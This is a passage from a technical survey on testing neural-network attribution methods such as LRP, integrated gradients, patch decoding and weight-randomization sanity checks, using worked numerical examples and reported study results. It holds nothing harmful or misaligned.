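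LXT comes in two versions. The explicit version replaces functions one by one. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* provides modified copies of the model code for several language models. For an image transformer, it traces the calculation and replaces the functions it finds. The faster version, which LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* recommends for most users, patches the model so that gradient times input gives the relevance. Both are supposed to leave the forward pass unchanged.

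Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, swap layers for a different reason. They treat each layer as an input-dependent matrix, $y=W(x)\,x$. The ordinary gradient includes a term for how $W$ changes with $x$. Their method, the pullback, omits this term by holding $W$ fixed at its current value and sending the signal back through the transpose of $W$.

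The derivative and the pullback differ for GELU, an activation function common in transformers. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. At $z=1$, the multiplier and the output are both 0.841. The pullback uses only this multiplier, but the derivative is 1.083 because raising $z$ also raises $\Phi(z)$.

For ReLU and max pooling the pullback equals the gradient, so Satkiewicz and colleagues also soften these layers in the backward pass. They replace the ReLU's derivative, which is 0 or 1, with $\Phi(z/\tau)$, using $\tau=0.6$ in their experiments. For example, $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at $(2,-0.3)$ has output 2 and gradient $(1,0)$, but its softened pullback is about $(1.00,0.31)$. The second input gets a positive score although small changes to it don't change the output. The justification is that $\Phi(z/\tau)$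 is the average of the ReLU's derivative over normally distributed noise around $z$. Interpreting the softened pullback of a whole deep network as such an average also requires assuming that the inputs to different neurons vary independently nearby. Satkiewicz and colleagues consider this less plausible for attention layers and don't soften them.

### Using the recorded operations instead

Swapping layers takes work for every new architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which avoids this work by leaving the model unchanged. During a forward pass, PyTorch records a graph of basic operations, such as additions and matrix multiplications, so that it can compute gradients later. DynamicLRP goes through this graph from output to input and applies an LRP rule at each operation. It needs rules for 47 operations, and new layer types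 built from those operations need no new rules.

PyTorch stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The derivative of $a+b$ is 1 for both terms, so PyTorch discards $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. When a value is missing, DynamicLRP postpones the division and continues towards the input until it finds a stored value. It then recomputes the missing value from the stored one and applies the postponed steps. On 15 architectures for images, text and sound, DynamicLRP had rules for 31,464 of 31,465 operations. The exception was in Wav2Vec2, a speech model.

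DynamicLRP explains the original forward pass, so a faulty swap can't change the target logit. The recomputed values could still differ from the originals in the last digits, which would slightly change the attribution map.

### Where a swapped model can lose bits

Two layers with the same formula can give different bits if they do the arithmetic in a different order. This is most likely in attention. A fused attention kernel computes the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum in a single program. It usually processes the tokens in blocks, rescales its running totals as larger scores appear, and never stores the full table of attention weights. LRP rules for attention require those weights, so tools compute attention in separate steps, as Satkiewicz and colleagues did for their transformer. They describe all their replacements as preserving the exact outputs. That is true of the formulas,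 but the bits can still change if the original model runs a fused kernel.

Folding batch normalisation into the weights has a similar effect. In a trained network, batch normalisation multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds another. Tools can merge it with the layer before by changing that layer's weights and bias. Suppose that the weight is 0.1, the input is 10 and the normalisation multiplies by 3. In double precision,

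$$(0.1\times 10)\times 3=3,\qquad (0.1\times 3)\times 10=3.0000000000000004$$

Even the trick for giving a layer a new backward pass can cost precision. Let $b$ be the correct forward value and $a$ an expression with the desired gradient. Satkiewicz and colleagues compute

$$y=a-\mathrm{stop}(a)+\mathrm{stop}(b)$$

where "stop" keeps a value but blocks its gradient. From left to right, $a-a$ is exactly 0, so $y$ is exactly $b$ (apart from the sign of a zero). Programmers often write the same idea as $a+\mathrm{stop}(b-a)$. In single precision, with $a=1000$ and $b=0.1$, this version returns about 0.09998, because $b-a$ has to be rounded to a number near −1000.

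### Checking the logits before trusting a map

A tester should compare both models' logits on the same inputs that the maps will explain. Comparing only the predicted class isn't enough, because the class can stay the same while every logit changes. Both models need the same weights, number format and batch size, and both must be in evaluation mode, since training mode may drop activations at random.

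An intermediate model makes the comparison much more informative. It has attention written out and any normalisation folded in, like the swapped model, but keeps ordinary gradients:

| Comparison | What differs | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, run twice | nothing | equal bits |
| Original and intermediate model | order of the arithmetic | equality within a tolerance |
| Intermediate and swapped model | backward rules only | equal bits |

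The last comparison is the bit-exact replacement test. If it fails, the tool has changed the forward pass, and comparing the activations layer by layer will show where. The middle comparison needs a tolerance, which depends on the number format. LXT's examples load language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so two different logits near 20 differ by at least that much. Repeating this comparison in double precision will show whether the formulas agree.

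The test result also depends on the inputs. Software pads short texts to the length of the longest one in a batch and uses a mask to hide the padding from attention. If a tool's explicit attention code omits this mask, it will pass the test on single sentences but fail on padded batches.

Updates can break a swap that used to work. The LXT project page lists the PyTorch and model library versions on which its developers tested LXT, and a modified copy of a model's code won't include later changes to the original. The test is therefore worth repeating after every update.

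Equal logits don't prove that the swap took place, because the logits would also be equal if nothing had been replaced. This can happen when a tool looks for ReLU layers but the model calls ReLU as a plain function. LXT can print every function it found and replaced, and a tester should read that list. In LXT's image-transformer example, one function has no replacement, which is harmless only because the backward pass never uses that function.

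Another way to check the pullback is to switch off softening. For a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, the pullback should then equal the ordinary gradient. If it doesn't, the new backward code has a fault that comparing logits can't reveal.

### Equal logits don't justify the backward rule

If a model passes these checks, its attribution map is for the right output. The map may still explain that output poorly, because any number of backward rules can be used with the same forward pass.

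LRP's γ-rule gives positive contributions extra weight by multiplying them by $1+\gamma$ before dividing the relevance. For class 1 of the linear example, whose contributions are 6 and −1, it gives $(6,-1)$ with $\gamma=0$, about $(5.45,-0.45)$ with $\gamma=1$ and about $(5.01,-0.01)$ with $\gamma=100$. The logit is 5 in all three cases. LXT's image-transformer example computes 15 heatmaps with different values of γ, with a suggestion to judge them by eye. Someone choosing this way will probably pick the most plausible map, which may not be the most faithful.

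Addition is enough to produce a disagreement. Suppose that a relevance of 2 arrives at the sum $3+(-1)=2$. LXT divides it in proportion to the terms, giving 3 and −1. DynamicLRP uses their absolute values,

$$R_a=\frac{|a|}{|a|+|b|}\,R$$

which gives 1.5 and 0.5. Both count as LRP and both conserve the total, but they disagree about whether the second term counted for or against the output.

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compared two sets of rules on the text classifier BERT. An attention layer multiplies attention weights by value vectors, which carry the tokens' content. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to the weights and half to the values. CP-LRP, an earlier method, treats the weights as constants and gives everything to the values. You and colleagues measured how well each method's scores correlated with occlusion, which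 here meant hiding one token at a time. They also removed tokens in order of their scores and measured the gap between removing the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring ones first:

| Data and measure (higher is better) | AttnLRP | CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Short film-review texts (SST), correlation with occlusion | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| SST, removal gap | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB), correlation with occlusion | 0.25 | 0.26 |
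| IMDB, removal gap | 6.36 | 6.75 |

On SST, the better rule depends on the measure. You et al. suspect AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on a linear approximation around the current scores and may miss the large change that removing a token causes. When they applied CP-LRP to one layer at a time, the gains were largest in the middle and later layers. CP-LRP avoids both the softmax rule and the equal split, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from each.

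Lee and colleagues also found that neither DynamicLRP nor AttnLRP was better overall. DynamicLRP had the larger removal gap on the image network VGG-16 (1.77 against 1.69), while AttnLRP had the larger gap on film reviews with a small Llama language model (3.73 against 3.18).

Satkiewicz and colleagues got more consistent results. Replacing gradients with pullbacks improved 46 of 60 comparisons across three networks, worsened seven and left seven inconclusive. On the image network ResNet-50, mean infidelity was 83.3 for the plain gradient and 6.0 for the softened pullback. This is good evidence that pullbacks predict the tested perturbations better, once each map is rescaled for the best fit. But those perturbations replaced whole patches of the image with random values, so the result supports using pullbacks for large changes, while the gradient remains correct for very small ones.

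The LXT page lists the language model Qwen 3 as experimental because its attributions lean towards the first token, which may make them misleading. A logit comparison would not have detected this problem.

### Implementation invariance

When a tester replaces the whole network, the logits are equal by design and the map is under test. Implementation invariance requires that

$$f(x)=g(x)\ \text{for every }x\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi(f,x)=\phi(g,x)\ \text{for every }x$$

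where $\phi(f,x)$ is the map for network $f$ at input $x$. The two networks must agree on every possible input, not just on a test set.

Gradients satisfy the requirement wherever the function is smooth, because the derivative depends only on the function, and the chain rule gives the same result for any correct way of writing it. Software can return a different result where a component of the function has a kink. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ always equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 0 at $x=0$ because it sets the derivative of ReLU there to 0. A tester should keep inputs away from such points, which takes some care with images that store black pixels as 0.

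LRP has no counterpart to the chain rule that would, in general, keep its relevances the same when a computation is rewritten without changing its output. You et al. show this with the product $f(x)=x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2,3,4)$, where the output is 24. AttnLRP's rule gives half of the relevance to each factor at every multiplication, so the inputs receive relevances of $(6,6,12)$ if a program multiplies the first two inputs first, and $(12,6,6)$ if it starts with the last two.

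- For $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$, the relevance of 24 splits into 12 for $x_1x_2$ and 12 for $x_3$. The first 12 then splits into 6 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. The map is $(6,6,12)$.
- For $x_1\,(x_2x_3)$, 12 goes to $x_1$ and 12 to $x_2x_3$, which splits into 6 and 6. The map is $(12,6,6)$.

The most important input changes from $x_3$ to $x_1$ although the function is the same. Every number here is a small whole number, so rounding plays no part. Methods that depend only on the function give one map for both programs:

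| Method | $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$ | $x_1\,(x_2x_3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with equal splitting | (6, 6, 12) | (12, 6, 6) |
| Gradient | (12, 8, 6) | (12, 8, 6) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | (8, 8, 8) | (8, 8, 8) |
| Occlusion, baseline value 0 | (24, 24, 24) | (24, 24, 24) |

Longer products make the problem worse. If a program multiplies ten inputs from left to right, the last one receives half of the relevance and each of the first two receives 1/512.

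DynamicLRP's rule for addition has the same weakness. For $3+(-1)+2=4$, adding the first two terms first gives relevances of $(1.5,0.5,2)$, while adding the last two first gives about $(3,0.33,0.67)$. The ordinary proportional rule gives $(3,-1,2)$ either way, so whether LRP fails depends on the rule. In ReLU networks, the basic rule matches gradient times input if biases receive their share of the relevance, and it then passes wherever the gradient does.

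You et al. also tested a trained network. They removed the softmax from an attention layer, which left the product of the queries $Q$, the keys $K$ and the values $V$. This product is the same whether one computes $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$. They built both versions with the same weights and trained them to recognise handwritten digits, with 85% accuracy. The AttnLRP maps for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. For integrated gradients and occlusion, the correlation was 1.

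Integrated gradients passed the invariance test but still correlated at −0.37 with occlusion on these networks. AttnLRP's correlation with occlusion was about 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Standard transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping. The experiment shows that the rule can fail in a trained network, but not how often this failure matters in an ordinary transformer.

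A tool can reduce the problem by treating a group of operations as one. For the triple product, a single equal split among all three inputs gives $(8,8,8)$, whatever order the program multiplies them in. Researchers already fold batch normalisation into neighbouring layers before applying LRP to image networks, so that equivalent networks receive the same map. You et al. suggest a similar approach for whole attention blocks.

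### Shifting the input and correcting the bias

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, designed a test in which the input and the network change together. They add a constant $m$ to every input and correct the biases of the first layer to cancel it. For a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the new bias is $b-w\cdot m$, so

$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b$$

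The first layer outputs the same activations as before, so everything above it stays the same, including the gradient with respect to the input.

In the linear example, the class 1 logit is $3x_1-x_2$ and the input is $(2,1)$. Subtracting 1 from both inputs gives $(1,0)$. The correction is $-(3\times(-1)-1\times(-1))=2$, so the new network computes $3x_1-x_2+2$:

| | Original network at (2, 1) | Corrected network at (1, 0) |
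|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (6, −1) | (3, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) in both | (6, −1) | (3, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted with the input | (6, −1) | (6, −1) |

This tests what Kindermans and colleagues call input invariance. It isn't quite a test of implementation invariance, because the two networks are different functions that agree only after the shift, $f_2(x+m)=f_1(x)$. With real images, the comparison may need a tolerance, because subtracting 1 from pixel values can round them.

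They ran the test on handwritten digits with a three-layer network. One version of the images had pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical heatmaps for both versions. Gradient times input, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and a version of LRP gave different ones. Averaging over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, did not change whether the underlying method passed.

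Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was a black image in each version's own encoding. When Kindermans and colleagues then added a chequerboard pattern to every image instead of a constant, integrated gradients failed with every baseline they tried, including a uniform image at the lowest pixel value. That uniform image no longer represents black in the new encoding, where a black image becomes the chequerboard itself. If the tester shifts the baseline along with the input, both $x-x'$ and the gradients along the path stay the same, so integrated gradients passes for any shift. The failures therefore show that a baseline must represent the same picture in both encodings, not that the integration is at fault.

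Gradient times input has no baseline to move. It multiplies the gradient by the stored pixel value, so its map depends on how the pixels are encoded. Shifting the linear example by $(-1,-4)$ changes the input to $(1,-3)$, and a bias of −1 keeps the logit at 5. Gradient times input is now $(3,3)$, so the second coordinate seems to raise the logit as much as the first. An adversary can exploit this, and Kindermans and colleagues used the same idea to put a hand-drawn cat into the heatmap of a digit.

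### The same logits with three kinds of patch map

In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) constructed a more striking case for vision transformers, using a different kind of explanation called patch decoding. This method applies the output layer to the token of every image patch, instead of only to the classification token as usual, and displays the resulting logits as a map. People often expect the patches that show the object to score highest.

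In the toy model of Schaffer and colleagues, each patch $n$ carries a positive number $e_n$, its evidence for a given class. The attention layer adds up the evidence of all the patches, multiplies the total by a constant $\alpha$ and adds the result to every token. The output layer divides by $\alpha$. For the classification token, which carries no evidence of its own, $\alpha$ cancels:

$$\text{class logit}=\sum_k e_k,\qquad \text{score of patch }n=\frac{e_n}{\alpha}+\sum_k e_k$$

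These formulas belong to the linear version of the model, without a fixed factor for each class. With three patches, evidence of 6 for the object and 1 for each piece of background, the results are:

| $\alpha$ | Class logit | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| −1 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 1024 | 8 | 8.006 | 8.001 |

The first map highlights the object, the second highlights the background, and the third is almost uniform. The class logit is 8 in all three cases, and here it is also bit-identical because multiplying and dividing by a power of two causes no rounding. Setting a patch's evidence to zero lowers the class logit by 6 or 1, depending on the patch, regardless of $\alpha$.

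Schaffer and colleagues prove the general result for a version whose output layer takes a logarithm, which makes it the best possible classifier for their artificial images. On average over images, the map favours the object for every positive $\alpha$ and the background for every $\alpha\le-1$. These solutions all have exactly the same loss, so the loss can't make training favour one of them.

Similar differences appear in trained models. For 19 of the 25 image classifiers that Schaffer and colleagues examined, the average score was usually higher on the object than on the background. For four it was usually lower, and two showed no clear tendency. The object scored higher in 92.2% of images for DeiT-B, a vision transformer, but in 1.4% for DeiT-S, a smaller model from the same family. In experiments with artificial images, the same architecture trained on the same data could produce either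 kind of map, depending on the random starting point.

These trained classifiers compute different functions, so only the toy model is a strict test of implementation invariance. It has a single attention block and can't predict how a particular real model will behave. It also doesn't test gradient-based attribution, which gives the same map at every $\alpha$. The result still shows decisively that a patch-decoding map can highlight the background without the classifier being faulty, and can highlight the object without explaining the decision.

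### Do different internals deserve different maps?

Defenders of LRP can answer that the tests it failed assume the functional view of faithfulness, and that on the computational view, networks with the same output but different internals may correctly have different maps.

A version of this defence is reasonable for the triple product. Suppose one company supplies a part that computes $x_1x_2$ and another supplies $x_3$. Dividing the credit equally between the companies, and then equally within the first, gives $(6,6,12)$. This is the Owen value, which adapts the Shapley value to players who belong to groups. If one company instead supplied $x_1$ and the other computed $x_2x_3$, the right division would be $(12,6,6)$. LRP's maps are therefore correct attributions for grouped inputs, as long as the groups are meaningful.

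The two versions in the attention experiment have the same weights and differ only in which matrix product is computed first, so the difference between them means very little. Programmers usually choose the order for speed, and the faster order depends on the length of the input. It would be strange if that choice changed how important a token is.

Supporters of this defence would have to name the internal fact that the difference between the maps describes, and find an experiment on the internals whose result depends on that fact. Removal doesn't provide one for the triple product. In the first program, setting any of $x_1$, $x_3$ or the intermediate product $x_1x_2$ to zero lowers the output by 24, so nothing in these results corresponds to a score of 6 for $x_1$ and 12 for $x_3$. The map would also have to predict the results of such experiments better than a map that depends only on the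 function. Otherwise any method that fails an invariance test could use the same defence, including one that assigns scores by layer name.

Another objection to patch decoding is that it can accurately describe a part of the network that had no role in the output. In the toy model, the scores of 2 and 7 correctly describe numbers inside the network, but the class logit doesn't depend on the final patch tokens, so changing them wouldn't change the decision.

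### Models that are only about equally accurate

Invariance tests need networks that compute the same function. People more often have several models with similar accuracy, but these should not be required to produce the same maps, because they may compute different functions. Suppose that two inputs are always equal in the available data. The models $f(x)=x_1$ and $g(x)=x_2$ then make identical predictions on all of it, but their correct gradient maps are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Changing one input without the other would make their predictions differ.

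In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) use models from a Rashomon set, a collection of models that perform almost equally well on the same task. When the correct result is unknown, metamorphic testing checks whether results relate to each other as they should. Spieker and colleagues require differences between maps to match differences in behaviour, rather than requiring the maps to be equal.

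They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, one of Californian house prices and one of wine quality, and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine. They computed SHAP and LIME scores, changed one feature at a time and recorded how often the results broke each expected relation:

| Expected relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
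|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature affects the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If their top features differ, each model is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| Changing a low-scoring feature has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
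| The top two scores are in proportion to their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The third relation is relevant to the defence of LRP. If maps differed because the models worked differently, the difference should usually show up in their sensitivities. It did in only about a quarter to a third of the pairs, which Spieker and colleagues describe as close to the result for random scores. They conclude that differences between the explanations often come from the explanation method rather than the models.

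The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. With SHAP, only 10% to 12% of pairs disagreed about the top feature. SHAP also measures a feature's contribution relative to other data, so a feature can have a small score and a steep slope. In addition, the relation can reject correct maps, because it requires each model to be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. For two linear models with slopes $(5,4)$ and $(2,3)$, correct gradient maps would show the first feature as most influential in the first model and the second feature as most influential in the second. But the first model is more sensitive to both features, so the second model fails the requirement. Spieker and colleagues also describe the score in a way that suggests comparing the two features within each model, which would avoid this problem. No neural network was accurate enough to be included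 in either set, so the result may not apply to the classifiers discussed here.

Agreement between maps is just as hard to interpret. LIME ranked the same feature highest for all 27 wine models on every test input. That feature may dominate in all of them, or LIME's simple local models may hide the differences. Spieker and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

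## Replacing weights, and building models whose correct attribution is known

A network's behaviour comes from its trained weights, so if someone replaces those weights with random numbers and the attribution map stays the same, the map can't be explaining what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built the best-known replacement test on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Theory implies that the map should change, but not by how much, so there is no exact result to compare with. Other researchers get exact predictions by building a network or a dataset for which they know part of the correct attribution in advance.

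### Randomizing weights from the output downward

The test works as follows:

1. Compute the trained network's map for one input and one target class.
2. Replace the output layer's weights with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, recompute, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

The target class has to stay fixed, because a randomized network usually predicts some other class, and switching to that class could by itself change the map.

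Adebayo and colleagues randomized the image network Inception v3 in 17 stages. In a separate test, they randomized a single layer and left the rest trained, which shows which layers' weights a map depends on. They compared maps by structural similarity (SSIM), by rank correlation with and without the signs of the scores, and by HOG, which compares the directions of edges.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed at any stage, so that method failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed. The rank-1 convergence described earlier makes positive-only LRP rules similarly insensitive to the upper layers' weights.

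Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave a split result. In a picture of a bird, the outline remained visible after several stages, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. With signs kept, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A linear model with four pixels shows how this can happen. Let the pixel values be $(10,8,1,0)$, the trained weights $(1,-2,4,3)$ and the random weights $(-2,1,-0.5,3)$:

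| Method | Trained map | Random map | Rank correlation, signs kept | Rank correlation, absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −2, 4, 3) | (−2, 1, −0.5, 3) | 0 | −0.4 |
| Gradient times input | (10, −16, 4, 0) | (−20, 8, −0.5, 0) | −1 | 0.8 |

Bright pixels get large scores with almost any weights, and a pixel with value 0 always gets a score of exactly 0. A plot of the absolute scores therefore looks like the input image.

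*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect by computing integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by $x-x'$. On Inception, omitting the multiplication roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomized maps. On the text classifier BERT, the randomized maps no longer resembled the original with or without the multiplication. Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain that a token's score is a sum over the many numbers that represent the token, so positive and negative terms largely cancel.

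They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier, which is good advice. But the multiplier isn't a flaw, because the scores sum to the change in output only when it is included. Without it, the scores measure average sensitivity.

If replacing weights leaves the attribution map bit-identical, the method did not use those weights for that input. For example, attention rollout gives bit-identical maps when only the output layer is randomized, because it never uses that layer. Its map does change when the whole network is randomized, because the attention weights change, so a tester who skips the intermediate stages would miss the failure.

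### Training on shuffled labels

In their second check, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the same architecture until its training accuracy exceeded 95%. Such a network has to memorize its training set, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. They compared its attribution maps with those of a normally trained network on the same test images.

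Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, so the digit was still easy to recognise.

A changed map is harder to interpret after shuffling the labels than after randomizing the weights, because two networks trained on correct labels from different random starting points also give somewhat different maps. A tester should train such a pair as a control and check whether shuffling the labels changes the map more than changing the starting point does.

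### Weight randomization in recent studies

Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, trained classifiers to recognise crop diseases from photographs of leaves. They randomized one of them from the output downward and measured the rank correlation with the original maps on 40 images of apple leaves:

| Randomized so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
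| and the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| and the four blocks before it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

They conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails, because much of its map depends on the image's structure rather than on what the classifier learned. Their version of SmoothGrad takes absolute values, so the table can't show whether the signs changed.

Another of their experiments provides a control for these results. They trained networks by federated learning, in which several clients train a shared model without pooling their images, and compared maps from four of them, all over 98% accurate, with the ordinary network's. SmoothGrad maps from the ordinary network had a correlation of only 0.61 to 0.67 with those from the federated networks, lower than the 0.75 with those from a copy of that network with a randomized classifier. Grad-CAM maps were more alike between accurate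 networks (0.74 to 0.76) than after randomization (0.39), as expected. The two comparisons used different sets of images, but the reversal for SmoothGrad still supports the conclusion of Saini and Manikandan.

SmoothGrad appeared to find disease more often than Grad-CAM, with its highest-scoring pixel on diseased tissue in 62% of images, against 32%. Saini and Manikandan point out that lesions have strong contrast, so a method driven by the image alone would find them too.

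Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, describes a small transformer for medical images that produces its own map. It computes evidence for each class at each of 196 patches, and the average of this evidence is the logit. Angelakis randomized all the weights and compared the maps for 28 images. The last column gives the overlap between the top tenths of patches, for which unrelated maps would score about 0.10:

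| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-tenth overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

By cosine similarity, the built-in map hardly changed. By the overlap, almost nothing was left of it. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps with no negative scores, because it mostly reflects their shared average level. The maps $(10,11,12)$ and $(12,11,10)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.989 although they rank the patches in opposite orders. For two unrelated maps whose scores vary around their mean by a fraction $v$, the cosine similarity is about

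$$\frac{1}{1+v^2}$$

so a variation of 20% is enough to give 0.96.

The table doesn't support Angelakis's description of integrated gradients as the most clearly sensitive to the weights on all the measures. Integrated gradients changed most by cosine similarity, but it kept a larger share of its top patches than every other method except attention rollout. RISE kept the smallest share, but it draws random masks, so part of its change may be due to that randomness.

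*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations themselves as well as the maps. It treats an attribution as a probability distribution $\Pi$ over paths from the output back towards the input, and measures how far apart the distributions for two networks are:

$$H=\sqrt{1-\sum_{\zeta}\sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}$$

where $\zeta$ is a path. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no path in common. Randomizing from the output downward raised $H$ from the first layer onward, and it levelled off near its value for a fully random network. The maps kept more of their structure. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, one form of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with its original map, ignoring the sign, after full randomization.

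The two measurements were almost unrelated from image to image. $H$ is therefore informative about the backward calculation, but the paper accepts that a high value doesn't make up for a map that stayed the same. A high value is also easy to reach in a deep network. If the paths agree to a factor of 0.8 at each of 16 layers, the sum is about $0.8^{16}=0.03$ and $H$ is 0.99.

### Noisy maps get good scores

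The best-known critique, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), centres on a disagreement between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on tests that randomize the weights, but they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients at finding the regions whose blurring lowers the network's output.

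Part of the reason is mathematical. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two maps within a small window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. A program that ignores the network and draws a fresh random map each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score.

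Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks resemble noise because the gradients vary abruptly between nearby inputs, and this resemblance helps the maps on this test. Measuring a noise floor doesn't solve the problem, because the gradient is the same on every repeat and the floor can be zero even when the map looks like noise.

Other measures have the opposite weakness. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and tested SplitLRP, which applies LRP after splitting the network into two parts. The rank correlation between the maps before and after randomization stayed at about 1.00 and the HOG similarity at about 0.99, but SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. Judged by SSIM alone, the maps would seem to have changed a lot. Similarly, in the original study, Grad-CAM maps on Inception stayed about as close to their originals by SSIM as guided backpropagation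 maps did, although Grad-CAM passed overall and guided backpropagation failed.

### What a partly random network still computes

The test also assumes that the correct map changes a great deal. Binder and colleagues give several reasons why it may not.

If the trained lower layers discard part of the input, no layer above them can respond to it, whether trained or random. In the example images, a lake surface and a lawn had low scores both before and after the upper layers were randomized. A faithful map has to keep these low scores, which makes it more similar to the original map.

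Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve more when that layer is randomized. Binder and colleagues randomized one of the last convolutional layers of ResNet-34, and the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their old values. The LRP map barely changed, and only its smaller component, which had passed through the randomized weights, looked different. A completely different map would have described this network badly.

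Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron receives activations of 10 and 1, each multiplied by a random weight from the same normal distribution with mean zero. When the contribution from the 10 is positive, the contribution from the 1 exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Places where the last trained layer responds strongly are therefore likely to dominate the output of the random layers above. This advantage shrinks if there are many weak activations. With a hundred activations of 1, their combined contribution exceeds a positive contribution from the 10 25% of the time.

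A network with random weights can produce an attribution map that resembles the input image. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform area, neighbouring pixels have the same pattern of active ReLUs and so the same gradient, while at an edge the pattern changes. The map therefore shows edges whatever the filter weights are, and for this network those edges are the correct gradient.

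### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the usual image datasets make it hard to see a change in the maps when weights are replaced. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and one with random weights may both produce maps that highlight it.

They therefore designed tasks in which only part of each image is relevant. In one, each image contains a digit and sometimes an added shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape, each with 99% accuracy. In another task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks, and their maps for random networks clearly differed.

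This is a serious objection to the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, since one clear change is enough to refute it. But the evidence consists of example heatmaps, a weak basis for comparing methods. And on ordinary photographs, guided backpropagation's maps still barely respond to the weights or the target class. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that a carefully run test may be so easy that it fails to separate good methods from bad ones.

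### Attempts to repair the test

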